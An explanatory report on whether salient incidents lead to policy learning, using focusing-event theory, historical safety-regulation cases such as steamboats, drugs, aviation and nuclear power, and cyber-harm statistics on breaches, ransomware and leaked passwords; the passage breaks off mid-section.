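# Whether security failures without visible catastrophe produce learning: salient incidents in cybersecurity policy

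## What is a salient incident, and what counts as learning from one?

In public policy research, an incident's salience is how much it stands out to the public, the press and lawmakers, regardless of how much harm it does. An airliner crash that kills 150 people is far more salient than the same number of road deaths spread over a country and a few days. Writers on technology often use this difference to explain why some fields have strict safety rules and others do not. They argue that boiler explosions, air crashes and poisoned medicines led to standards in their fields because nobody could overlook them. Stolen passwords and extortion by hackers also do large harm, but it is spread across so many victims in so many places that each share looks small. On this view, governments have regulated computer security too little because nobody has seen a catastrophe.

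*Why policy failure is a prerequisite for innovation in the public sector* (Policy & Politics, 2024) makes the general argument that, because decision makers misjudge risks, anything beyond a trivial policy change is unlikely until the existing policy has visibly failed. This is a strong claim because it makes visible failure a condition of real change. Air crashes that led to better rules are equally consistent with the weaker claim that failure merely helps. A good rule adopted without a prior catastrophe would count against the strong claim. If a catastrophe changed nothing, that would count against a different view, that catastrophe is enough to produce change.

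### The chain from harm to fewer failures

Spelled out, the claim is a chain of six steps:

1. Harm occurs.
2. Somebody sees it.
3. It gains the attention of the press and the public.
4. It reaches the agenda, the short list of problems on which lawmakers are working at a given time. (Agenda setting is the process by which some problems get on to that list and others stay off it.)
5. A rule changes.
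6. Later failures of the same kind become rarer.

The chain can break at any step. If a thief uses a stolen password two years after the theft, the victim may never connect the loss with the leak. A leak can fill the news for a day and never get a hearing in a legislature. School shootings in the United States do reach the agenda, but *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) notes that they rarely lead to policy change, because the issue is divisive and each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. Even when a new rule is passed, it may not fix the cause of the failure.

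### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, for which he interviewed people who worked on health care and transport policy in the United States. He described policymaking as three largely independent streams. The problem stream consists of the conditions that compete for lawmakers' attention. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists have worked out, often years earlier. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what interest groups want and what politicians take the public mood to be. A law becomes possible when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political climate come together, a brief opportunity that Kingdon called a window.

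Problems seldom open a policy window by themselves. Statistics may show that a danger is growing, and evaluations may show that an existing programme is failing, but Kingdon thought that such signs often needed "a little push" from a disaster, a symbol that caught on, or a policymaker's personal experience.

The USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, is a clear example of advocates using a policy window. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) points out that the American right had wanted many, if not most, of the Act's provisions for years. The attacks supplied a problem to attach these existing proposals to. Birkland also describes how, after any such event, advocates hurry to link their favoured solution to the disaster, while opponents try to delay until the alarm has faded and people begin to consider what the solution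 would cost.

Thomas Birkland, who has studied disasters and policy since the 1990s, wanted a concept that he could measure, and Kingdon's was too loose for that. Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, therefore kept only events that happen at a particular time and place, and gave criteria for them:

- **The event is sudden.** It comes with little or no warning, so that people discover the problem all at once and in a state of alarm.
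- **It is relatively rare.** An oil spill on a coast that industry has already fouled is one more insult in a long series, whereas a spill in a wilderness is news.
- **It does harm, or it reveals that greater harm is possible.** A near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, can therefore qualify.
- **The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or "community of interest".** The second phrase covers people who have something at stake in common without living in the same place, such as airline passengers.
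- **Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.** Officials and industry then have little chance to contain the matter before everyone else has heard of it.

Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell how much force an event will have until its effects appear. In his own research, he looked for effects over the two years after each event. Any test of the claim about catastrophes has to score an incident's salience before looking for a law that followed. If an incident counts as salient because a law followed it, then "salient incidents produce laws" is true by definition. A dramatic event also doesn't guarantee a result. In Birkland's study, the visible damage of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill moved Congress far more than the intangible effects of the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island did.

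### Attention, policy change and learning

Attention is the easiest part of the chain to measure. For every quarter from 1995 to 2020, DeLeo and colleagues counted *New York Times* stories about new diseases and entries about them in the *Congressional Record*, the transcript of what members of Congress say on the floor. Policy change is nearly as easy to find, because new laws, regulations and budgets are written down.

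*Learning in Organizations and Public Policy* defines learning in public policy as a process in which individuals apply new information and ideas to policy decisions. For testing what incidents do, it is more useful to define policy learning slightly more narrowly, as a change in rules based on a better understanding of why a failure happened. By this definition, a legislature that passes a bill in a panic has changed policy but may not have learned from the incident.

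The political scientist Peter May set out the standard types in a 1992 article, *Policy Learning and Failure*:

- **Instrumental learning** concerns the tools of policy, such as inspections, fines or subsidies, and whether they work. The evidence for it would be an amended rule together with a record (an evaluation, say, or testimony at a hearing) that ties the amendment to what went wrong.
- **Social learning** concerns the problem itself: what causes it, who is responsible for it and what the policy should aim at. Here one would look for lawmakers who explain the failure differently from before, and for a matching change in the goals or scope of the law.
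- **Political learning** concerns how to win. Advocates find better arguments, allies or moments for a proposal they already had. Their tactics would show it, and safety need not improve at all.

Suppose a shop leaks its customers' passwords and tells them six months late. If a legislature finds that its fines are too low to make firms report promptly and raises the fines, that is instrumental learning. If it instead concludes that relying on passwords at all is the problem and rewrites the law accordingly, that is social learning. If a party uses the leak to revive an old bill on another subject, that is political learning.

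DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law is not evidence of instrumental or social learning, and their own case supports this. Between March and August 2020, while COVID-19 dominated both Congress and the press, the United States enacted eleven laws in response to the disease. Almost all of them paid for relief, testing and care, or loosened the rules of existing programmes. The exception changed the terms of a loan scheme for small businesses after owners complained about limits on how they could spend the money, which is instrumental learning on a small scale. None of the eleven laws aimed to prevent another pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues wrote during the crisis and expected deeper reform later, so their finding is more about how quickly learning happens than about whether it happens.

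The order of events after September 11 gives reason to doubt that the policy changes came from learning. The commission that investigated the attacks began work more than a year after them and reported in 2004, when the Patriot Act and the new Department of Homeland Security were already in place. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, argues that the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had been reasonably well organised given the scale of the attacks. Congress nevertheless moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which coordinates disaster relief, into the new department. Attention shifted to terrorism, and in Birkland's judgement the country became worse at dealing with natural disasters. The attacks were highly visible and led to large changes in the rules, but the lesson drawn from them had little to do with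 how emergency management had performed.

Organisational learning is a lasting change in how a firm or agency works that makes a similar failure less likely. Making the change last is the hard part. Donahue and Tuohy, in *Lessons We Don't Learn*, found that emergency responders can identify lessons fairly easily, but that the lessons tend to be "isolated and perishable". The same mistakes recur in incident after incident. Good evidence of organisational learning would be a changed procedure that is still in use after the people who remember the failure have left, along with fewer repeats of that failure.

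A published list of lessons is weaker evidence of learning than it seems. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Birkland describes how investigations tend towards simple explanations and deflect blame from the powerful. Cambridge's Bennett School (2019) uses public inquiries as its example of lessons that nobody ever applies. Stark (2019), in *Policy learning and the public inquiry*, considers this too pessimistic. After 100 interviews across four international cases, he found that inquiries regularly produce instrumental learning and learning within organisations, and that substantial reforms follow. Much may depend on who is learning. O'Donovan (2017), in *Policy Failure and Policy Learning*, compared three American towns and cities after tornadoes and attributed the link between failure and learning to earlier experience of the problem and the capacity to learn from it.

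### Data breaches, credential leaks and ransomware

A data breach is unauthorised access to stored information or unauthorised disclosure of it. An intruder may copy a hospital's patient records, or an employee may leave a customer database open to anyone on the internet. The owner still has the data afterwards, so they may not notice the breach. Many governments have therefore passed breach notification laws, which require organisations to tell the affected people or the authorities. These laws complicate the last step of the chain, since a country that adopts one will count more breaches even if fewer occur.

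A credential leak is a data breach that exposes the means of logging in: passwords, digital keys, or tokens (strings of characters that a program presents in place of a password). Most of the harm comes from the break-ins it makes possible. People reuse passwords, so criminals try the leaked ones on email accounts, banks and employers' networks, sometimes years later.

Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals data so that its operators can demand payment. It usually encrypts an organisation's files, making them unreadable without a key that the attackers hold. Many gangs also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. Locking files, unlike silently stealing data, can stop work at once, and a hospital may have to turn patients away.

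### An airliner crash and a password leak

DeLeo and colleagues scored COVID-19 against Birkland's criteria. The same exercise works for other events, such as an airliner crash that kills everyone on board or the theft of several million passwords from an online shop.

| Criterion | Airliner crash | Leak of several million passwords |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes | Partly: the theft may be quick, but the damage arrives over years |
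| Relatively rare | Yes | No |
| Harmful, or revealing possible harm | Yes | Yes, though most of the harm is only possible at first |
| Concentrated on an area or community | Yes | Weakly |
| Known to policymakers and public at once | Yes | No |

The leak most clearly fails the criterion about when people learn of an event. The thief knows first, the shop may not find out until months later, its lawyers and perhaps a regulator hear next, and the customers hear last, by email. By the time the public hears, the leak is old and the firm has had time to prepare its account. DeLeo and colleagues marked COVID-19 down on this criterion because American health officials knew of the virus at least a week before the public did, and the delay for a password leak is usually longer than that.

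Concentration is more debatable. The victims may live anywhere, do not know one another, and share only an account at the same shop, though one could call them a community of interest because the shop has an exact list of them. A leak confined to the patients of one hospital would meet this criterion better.

The leak meets the harm criterion because Birkland's wording requires only possible harm. But meeting it means less than it seems to, because harm from a leak is harder to trace than deaths in a crash. Someone has to show that a particular emptied bank account resulted from a particular leak, and the same password may have been exposed in several leaks.

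Birkland, following Kingdon, explains why air crashes draw so much attention by comparing them with car accidents. Flying is safer than driving, but a plane crash can kill many people at once in one place. Crashes close together also reinforce each other. The transport experts Kingdon interviewed mentioned aviation accidents only in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago the next year. Password leaks resemble car accidents in that their harm is dispersed, but they leave no visible physical damage.

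An event with a poor score can still dominate the agenda. COVID-19 was neither sudden nor concentrated, and officials knew of it before the public did, yet it pushed almost everything else off the agenda. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to how fast cases mounted, and they propose sorting crises by how fast the signs of trouble accumulate and how long the effects last. Password leaks look most like their slow and lasting kind, which overlaps with what other researchers call a creeping crisis. DeLeo and colleagues' example of this kind is avian influenza, which never became a pandemic but stayed in view for years. In response, American policymakers revised how the government organises for health emergencies and revisited the liability laws for vaccines. If leaks follow that pattern, policymakers could learn from accumulating figures without any single shock. That learning would probably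 be instrumental, meaning that they would prepare better for the next leak but leave the causes of leaks mostly unaddressed.

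## Did visible accidents create the safety standards of engineering?

Most accounts of how safety regulation began start with a disaster and end with a law. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) reports that scholars commonly say new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. The dates roughly fit this pattern for steam boilers, medicines and airliners, but most of these rules have a history that begins before the accident, as the last column of the table shows.

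| Accident | Deaths | Rule that followed | Delay | Already under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat *Moselle*, April 1838 | 85 to 151 | Steamboat act, July 1838 | Under 3 months | Senate had passed a bill |
| Seven steamboat explosions, 1852 | Over 700 | Steamboat act, August 1852 | Up to 8 months | Complaints about the 1838 act |
| Grover shoe factory, March 1905 | 58 | Massachusetts boiler rules, 1907; national code, 1915 | 2 and 10 years | Insurers' inspections since 1866 |
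| Elixir Sulfanilamide, autumn 1937 | About 105 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 1938 | 8 months | Bills since June 1933 |
| Grand Canyon air collision, June 1956 | 128 | Federal Aviation Act, August 1958 | 26 months | White House review of air traffic |
| Thalidomide, withdrawn in Germany in November 1961 | Thousands of deformed newborns, many of whom died, nearly all outside the US | Drug amendments, October 1962 | 11 months | Senate hearings since 1959 |
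| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | None at the time | Industry's own inspectorate, December 1979 | 9 months | Little |
| *Exxon Valdez*, March 1989 | None from the spill itself | Oil Pollution Act, August 1990 | 17 months | Fourteen years of deadlocked bills |

### Steamboat boilers

The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson cites these figures in a 1992 essay on steam engines and software, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Congress passed only one steamboat safety law in that period, and it was weak.

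*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) traces how Congress responded to a series of steamboat explosions. The *Aetna* blew up in New York harbour in 1824, killing 13 people. A bill on high-pressure boilers was promptly introduced in the House but failed soon after leaving committee. The *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 near Memphis in 1830, and an inspection bill failed two years later. Early in 1838 the Senate passed a bill at President Van Buren's urging. The *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati only after that vote, and the disaster moved the House to act. Estimates of the dead range from 85 to 150 according to Ohio Memory's *The Steamboat Moselle Disaster*, while Langlois and colleagues give 151.

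The *Moselle* was also one of several steamers lost in quick succession. An observer in Washington quoted by the historian John Brockmann heard in June that a burst boiler had sunk the *Pulaski*, and immediately recalled the *Moselle* and the *Home*, which had been lost the previous October. Southern members of Congress had friends aboard the *Pulaski*, which is close to what Kingdon meant by a policymaker's personal experience.

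The resulting 1838 act did almost nothing for safety. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, boat owners paid them five dollars per inspection, and the law gave no criteria for judging a boiler sound. Langlois and colleagues found that the act had no measurable effect on either explosions or deaths per million person-miles between 1825 and 1860, after allowing for the trend over time, the age of the fleet and crowding on board.

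In the eight months before the second act passed, seven explosions killed more than 700 people, according to the encyclopedia article *Steamboat Act of 1852*. The act required inspectors to test each boiler every year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working level. It also capped working pressure, required a safety valve in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it, and required engineers and pilots to be licensed. From 1853 to 1860, the explosion rate averaged a little over a third of the rate that Langlois and colleagues project from the earlier trend.

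Some of that drop may have had other causes. Just before 1852, separate pumps came into wide use that kept water flowing into the boilers while boats stood at the dock, where most explosions happened. Explosions per million person-miles had also already fallen by about 90 percent between 1825 and 1852, mostly without any effective law, as craftsmen improved valves, gauges and iron plate. Total deaths stayed high because traffic grew so fast.

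Knowledge of boilers was part of what changed between the two acts. After the *Helen McGregor*, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a society for applied science in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water inside the boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. Few people on the rivers heard about the findings, because the Institute published the report in its own journal and printed only 500 separate copies. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents reissued long abstracts of the report in a printing of 10,000, and three years later Congress passed a law with actual tests and limits.

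Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have done more for safety than the regulation did. If they are right, the most useful result of these disasters came from one that led to no law. The 1852 regime also involved mistakes. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) studies a patented safety guard that the Treasury introduced on the boats, and treats it as a failure of scientific technology.

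### The shoe factory and the boiler code

The 1852 act did not cover factory or locomotive boilers, which went on exploding for another half-century. On 20 March 1905, a boiler at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shot up through the building, which collapsed and burned, killing 58 people. Another shoe factory boiler exploded in Lynn, also in Massachusetts, late in 1906. The next year the state set up a Board of Boiler Rules, which issued legal requirements for how to build a boiler.

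After Massachusetts, other states began to write their own boiler rules, and a manufacturer could build a boiler that was legal in one state and illegal in the next. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee to draft a uniform code, and ASME published the first edition in 1915. States and cities then adopted the code into law. The Grover explosion led fairly directly to the Massachusetts rules, but the ASME code owed at least as much to manufacturers who wanted one set of rules.

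Insurers had started even earlier. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, combined its policies with regular inspections because preventing an explosion cost it less than paying for one. An insurer bears the losses from many small accidents, so it has a reason to prevent even explosions that newspapers don't report. But Hartford could inspect only its policyholders' boilers, which apparently left much undone. By Leveson's figures, boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain in 1905. The Grover factory explosion accounted for about 15 percent of the American deaths, and the rest came from explosions that hardly anyone remembers.

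Britain's low figure didn't come from a quick response to disaster either. In 1817, after an explosion on a boat and several in industry, a parliamentary committee recommended frequent boiler inspections, but Parliament did nothing. Associations of boiler owners and insurers took up inspections from the 1850s. Parliament made inspections compulsory in factories only in 1901, after most of the improvement had happened.

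### A poisoned medicine and a drug that America never approved

In 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, wanted to sell the new antibacterial drug sulfanilamide as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison. The company checked the product for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and no law required it to test for safety. The product killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recovered nearly all of the 240 gallons on the ground that the name "elixir" falsely implied the liquid contained alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal ground to seize it.

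No other case here ties the content of a rule so closely to an accident. David Cavers, a lawyer who helped draft the first bill in 1933, wrote in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the deaths would quite possibly have occurred even if Congress had passed any of the earlier versions. None of them required a company to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The final act did, and Cavers held the disaster directly responsible for that clause. Lawmakers had found a specific gap and closed it, which meets the definition of policy learning.

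The rest of the act owed much less to the elixir. Officials had drawn most of it from their long experience enforcing the 1906 food and drug law, and Cavers saw little reason at any point to doubt that some new law would pass. The argument was over how strong it would be. It went on in committee rooms for five years and drew so little public interest that the *New York Times* apparently put the bill on its front page only once, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Even after the deaths, the reformers didn't get everything they wanted. In March 1938, months after the poisonings, Congress gave control of drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, against the reformers' wishes. That June the House passed a bill that would have made it easier for apple growers to challenge limits on pesticide residue in court, but negotiators from both chambers softened that provision.

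Dinitrophenol, another new drug of the 1930s, had already killed and blinded people. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, pointed out in 1937 that it was still doing both, yet it had not led to a law. The harm was spread over several years, while the elixir's victims all died within a few weeks.

Thalidomide had a looser connection with the law that followed it. When Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, he was interested in prices and misleading advertisements, according to an FDA historian. Prices were already a political worry, and *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) describes a 1958 Federal Trade Commission report on the economics of antibiotics. By the summer of 1962 Kefauver's bill was losing momentum. He then told the press about thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe deformities in thousands of newborns abroad.

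Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve thalidomide in the United States, but the manufacturer had still sent more than 2.5 million tablets to American doctors for trials. A heavily altered version of Kefauver's bill became law in October 1962. Its best-known provision requires companies to prove that a drug works, as FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments* explains.

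But thalidomide did work as a sedative, and proof of effectiveness would not have revealed that it harmed unborn children. Other parts of the law fit the case better. Before the amendments, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Afterwards, it had to wait for approval. The amendments also tightened the rules for trials on patients. Kefauver's original proposals to lower prices were largely dropped. Thalidomide led to some instrumental learning, and it also helped pass the effectiveness requirement, which was unrelated to the disaster but probably good.

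### A collision over the Grand Canyon

On 30 June 1956 two airliners that had left Los Angeles the same morning collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. They were in airspace where pilots had to watch for other aircraft themselves. Congress soon paid for more radar and more controllers. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 then created a single agency to write the safety rules and manage airspace for both civil and military flights.

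Here too, planning began before the accident, in this case the Grand Canyon collision. An advisory group warned in December 1955 that the danger of collisions was becoming critical, and early in 1956 President Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis to plan for the airways. Curtis recommended an independent aviation agency in 1957, but the bill didn't appear until May 1958, after two more collisions, each between an airliner and a military jet, had killed 61 people within a month. The Grand Canyon collision made the plan more urgent, and the later ones showed why a single agency had to control military flights as well.

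*Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting* (Mowl, 2005) summarizes Kingdon's finding that transport policy reacts to crises more readily than health policy does. But aviation investigators also publish the causes of crashes, and airlines learn from each other's mistakes, so the Federal Aviation Act of 1958 accounts for only part of why flying became so safe.

### Oil spills, reactors, earthquakes and hurricanes

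Stories about famous laws can show that an accident came before a rule, but not how often accidents have any effect. To find that out, one has to start from the accidents, as Birkland did for four kinds of disaster. He measured the agenda of Congress by counting the witnesses at hearings on each hazard and classifying what they talked about and whether they criticised existing policy. He measured the news agenda by coverage in the *New York Times*. He then compared the periods before and after an event to see whether attention had risen and whether the subject of debate had shifted.

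Earthquakes and hurricanes do similar kinds of damage, but witnesses before Congress talked mostly about reducing future damage after earthquakes and mostly about relief for the victims after hurricanes. According to Mowl's summary, Birkland attributes this difference to the cohesive community of earthquake specialists who want stronger buildings and better preparation, since hurricanes had no comparable community. An event of a given size may lead to prevention in one field and only to compensation in another, depending on who is ready to interpret it.

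Oil spill policy depended heavily on events. Congress had argued for fourteen years over who should pay for spills and clean them up, especially over whether a federal liability law should override stricter state laws. In March 1989 the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Environmental groups already had proposals, and the spill gave them pictures of oiled birds and sea otters in a wilderness, as well as somebody to blame. Exxon first blamed ice in the shipping lane and then the captain, while its critics said the company had let an unfit man command a tanker. Further spills that summer kept attention on the issue. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 raised liability, left states free to set stricter rules and phased in double-hulled tankers.

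In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the state of the reactor, and about half of the core melted, but very little radiation escaped. The damage was hidden inside a building, and few people could follow the chain of technical faults that caused it. Supporters of nuclear power could argue that the containment had worked, while opponents could argue that the country had narrowly avoided a disaster. The two sides had been arguing for years, and the accident gave both of them new material. That division helps explain the weaker response that Birkland found in Congress.

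Most of the changes after Three Mile Island, however, came without new statutes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used its existing powers to order improvements in operator training, control rooms and emergency plans. The presidential commission on the accident had concluded that design flaws caused and compounded the operators' errors. Leveson writes that the plant's computer was printing alarms hours late, while the operators had minutes to decide. Before the accident, she writes, nuclear engineers had taken little interest in how operators would use the controls.

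After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry went further than its regulator. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each station, grades it, and reports the grade privately to the chief executive. Insurance premiums came to depend partly on these grades. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because an accident at a badly run plant could have closed well-run plants too. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one a year by the late 1990s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules over the same period, so the institute wasn't responsible for the whole decline. Still, the decline is good evidence that organisations learned from an accident that killed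 nobody at the time.

### Accidents that changed nothing

A history that starts from well-known rules will trace many of them to accidents, because people remember the accidents that led to change. Oil spills show how many others are forgotten. Hoffbauer and Ramos (2014) report that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration responded to 178 spills in 2009, to 60 spills and other incidents in 2010, the year of the BP disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, and to 44 in 2011. Most drew no attention from the press, campaigners or politicians. In *Silver Linings*, Matejova studies three spills that did change policy: the *Torrey Canyon*, Santa Barbara and the *Exxon Valdez*. Those cases can help explain how a spill changes policy, but they are little help in estimating how often that happens.

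A high death toll doesn't guarantee an effect either. The steamboat *Sultana* exploded near Memphis in April 1865 and killed well over a thousand people, more than any other American ship disaster. Newspapers that month were filled with Lincoln's assassination and the surrender of the main Confederate armies. Congress didn't overhaul the steamboat law until 1871.

Near misses are even easier to ignore. Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there also misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power, they found the open valve in about twenty minutes, and nothing melted. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to send its other customers a warning that could have prevented the later accident,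 but it had not gone out when the same sequence began at Three Mile Island.

Safety rules adopted without a disaster are easy to overlook because they have no dramatic story attached. Britain, for example, imposed strict insulation requirements on high-voltage electricity while the industry was still young. According to Leveson, British engineers in the 1890s thought that looser American rules had helped the industry grow but had led to more accidents. Critics blamed the strict British rules for the country's slow adoption of electricity.

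In these cases, accidents often determined when a rule passed but much less often supplied its content. Specialists had usually drafted the proposal already, sometimes for other reasons. The elixir clause is the clearest exception. It is hard to know what would have happened without the accidents. A drug law would probably have passed within a few years anyway, but fourteen years of deadlock over oil spills give no reason to expect the same of an oil spill law.

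### Road deaths

Car crashes kill people as visibly as boiler explosions do, but usually only one or a few at a time. By Langlois and colleagues' figures, steamboat explosions on the western rivers killed about 0.09 people per million person-miles in the decade before the 1852 act. American road accidents in the mid-1920s killed 0.18 people per million vehicle-miles, or about 0.09 per million person-miles if the average car carried two people. The comparison is rough, since the steamboat figure excludes fires and collisions and the road figure includes pedestrians. But the two risks were similar in size, and the political responses were very different. Langlois and colleagues quote the historian Louis Hunter, who thought "the shock of individual disasters" moved legislators more than any calculation of total losses.

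The National Safety Council counted the millionth American traffic death in December 1951. Congress did not require federal safety standards for new cars until 1966, when about 50,000 people a year were dying on the roads. No single crash prompted the law. In late 1965, the lawyer Ralph Nader had published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a book on dangerous car design. The following March, the president of General Motors apologised to a Senate subcommittee because the company had hired detectives to investigate Nader. The scandal was a salient event but not a catastrophe. Lawmakers also had decades of statistics and medical research on how crashes injure people.

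So diffuse harm can lead to a law, though in this case only after more than a million deaths. That delay is the best historical support for the view that people tolerate spread-out harm. But as with steamboats, people were learning before there was a national law. Deaths per million vehicle-miles fell by about two-thirds between the mid-1920s and 1957, and by more than half between 1957 and 1987. Better roads, cars, medical care and state traffic laws all contributed to the first decline.

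### Steam engines and software

Leveson wrote her essay because she saw software engineers repeating the history of steam engines. James Watt, whose engines used low-pressure steam, had opposed high-pressure steam as too dangerous. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines. Engines improved faster than boilers, and engineers did not understand what happened inside a boiler. They added safety valves and lead plugs that were supposed to melt when the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. Operators, who had little training and were pushed to override the safety devices, got most of the blame when a boiler burst.

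She found a counterpart for each of these in computing. Hardware had advanced faster than the methods for writing software. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, removed the usual hardware safety interlocks because they trusted the program to replace them, and put them back only after a series of massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. Another safety measure, like the lead plugs, was based on a poor understanding of the failure it was meant to prevent. For aircraft, some manufacturers had separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote on the answer. The idea came from hardware, where duplicate parts wear out at different times. But programs fail because of design errors, and experiments cast doubt on the assumption that separate teams make their errors independently.

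Leveson saw accidents as a slow and damaging way to learn. Engineers do learn by analysing failures and writing the lessons into codes, but the Franklin Institute learned more by bursting boilers on purpose. She wanted software engineers to test their methods by experiment and to set their own standards of competence before a government did. She also warned that a badly written standard could have no effect or even increase the danger, for example if legislators required a method that nobody had shown to work.

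The analogy is weaker when it comes to pressure for safety standards. When a boiler exploded, everyone in town knew which one had burst, but software can do harm that nobody connects with software. In *A Fire Code for Software?*, which mentions Leveson's essay, Jones (2018) refers to an estimate of perhaps 200 people killed or permanently injured each year and remarks that their deaths go unnoticed because they do not all happen at the same time.

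## How much harm do cyber incidents do, and who can see it?

Nobody has a count of cyber harm comparable to the decades of statistics on road deaths that Congress had when it regulated car design in 1966. The available figures each cover a different part of the damage. They come from victims who choose to complain, companies that disclose a breach, analysts who trace ransom payments and, in one study, hospital bills.

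### What victims report

The most widely quoted American total for losses comes from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), a website where anyone can report an online crime to the FBI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives $20.877 billion for 2025, 26 percent more than in 2024. The table shows some of the categories, with averages calculated from the totals.

| Type of crime, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
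|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,699 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.0 billion | $123,000 |
| Personal data breach | 67,456 | $1.3 billion | $19,500 |
| Data breach | 3,963 | $435 million | $109,800 |
| Identity theft | 31,675 | $186 million | $5,900 |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | $32 million | $9,000 |

Diffuse harm can still be large for individual victims. The average loss of $20,699 is serious for most households, and people aged 60 or over lost about $38,000 per complaint. The harm is diffuse mainly because the victims lost their money on different days to different criminals.

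Most of this money has little to do with failures of computer security. The FBI classes 85 percent of the losses as fraud that uses the internet, above all fake investments. The five crimes it calls cyber threats (data breaches, ransomware, other malicious software, networks of hijacked computers, and hijacked phone numbers) account for about $518 million, or 2.5 percent of the total. Adding personal data breaches brings the share to just under 9 percent. Reason Foundation's *Why more cybersecurity laws have not meant lower cyber losses* makes the same point about earlier years and warns that totals based on complaints can rise simply because more people complain.

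The true share is probably higher than 9 percent, because the FBI assigns each complaint only one type of crime. Suppose a criminal uses a stolen password to get into a company's email and then sends its customers an invoice with a false account number. A complaint about this would normally count as business email compromise, and the stolen password would not appear in the statistics.

### Why the ransomware figure is too low

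The ransomware figure is the least believable in the table. The FBI says the figure normally excludes lost business, wages, files and equipment, and the cost of hiring specialists to repair the damage. Some organisations report an attack without stating a loss, and others report directly to an FBI field office, whose cases aren't included in the total.

An average loss of $9,000 is far below what other sources suggest. In the working paper *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay roughly estimate that an attack costs the average American hospital $1.5 million in revenue. Pharmacy.biz's *UK health officials say patient's death partially down to cyberattack* reports that the 2024 attack on Synnovis, a company that runs laboratories for London hospitals, led to more than £32 million in costs. That is more than the losses in all 3,611 American complaints combined. The attack on the American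 billing company Change Healthcare in the same year cost its owner billions of dollars.

Ransom payments are easier to trace than other costs because gangs usually demand cryptocurrency, whose transactions are public. Chainalysis, a company that traces such payments, initially estimated that victims worldwide paid about $814 million in ransoms in 2024. The estimate misses payments to accounts that nobody has linked to a gang and excludes every cost except the ransom.

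Victims have reasons to stay silent. A company that quietly pays a ransom may avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, and an individual may be embarrassed or expect no help. In hospitals, an attack can also disable the electronic system staff use to report harm to patients. In *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) also found Reddit posts in which staff said they were afraid of losing their jobs if they reported problems. Nobody can verify these anonymous posts, but a hospital's official records are unlikely to show such pressure.

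Information can also come out late without anyone hiding it. In June 2026, two years after the Synnovis attack, Scroxton (2026) reported in *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward* that another hospital trust had confirmed the theft of its patients' data.

### The path of a leaked password

Leaked passwords are easy to count, but the financial harm they cause is very hard to estimate. Troy Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, a website where people can check whether their details have leaked. In November 2025 he added a collection of about 1.3 billion different passwords, 625 million of them new to the site. He works from files that criminals pass around, so his count misses leaks that remain private and includes passwords that people changed years ago.

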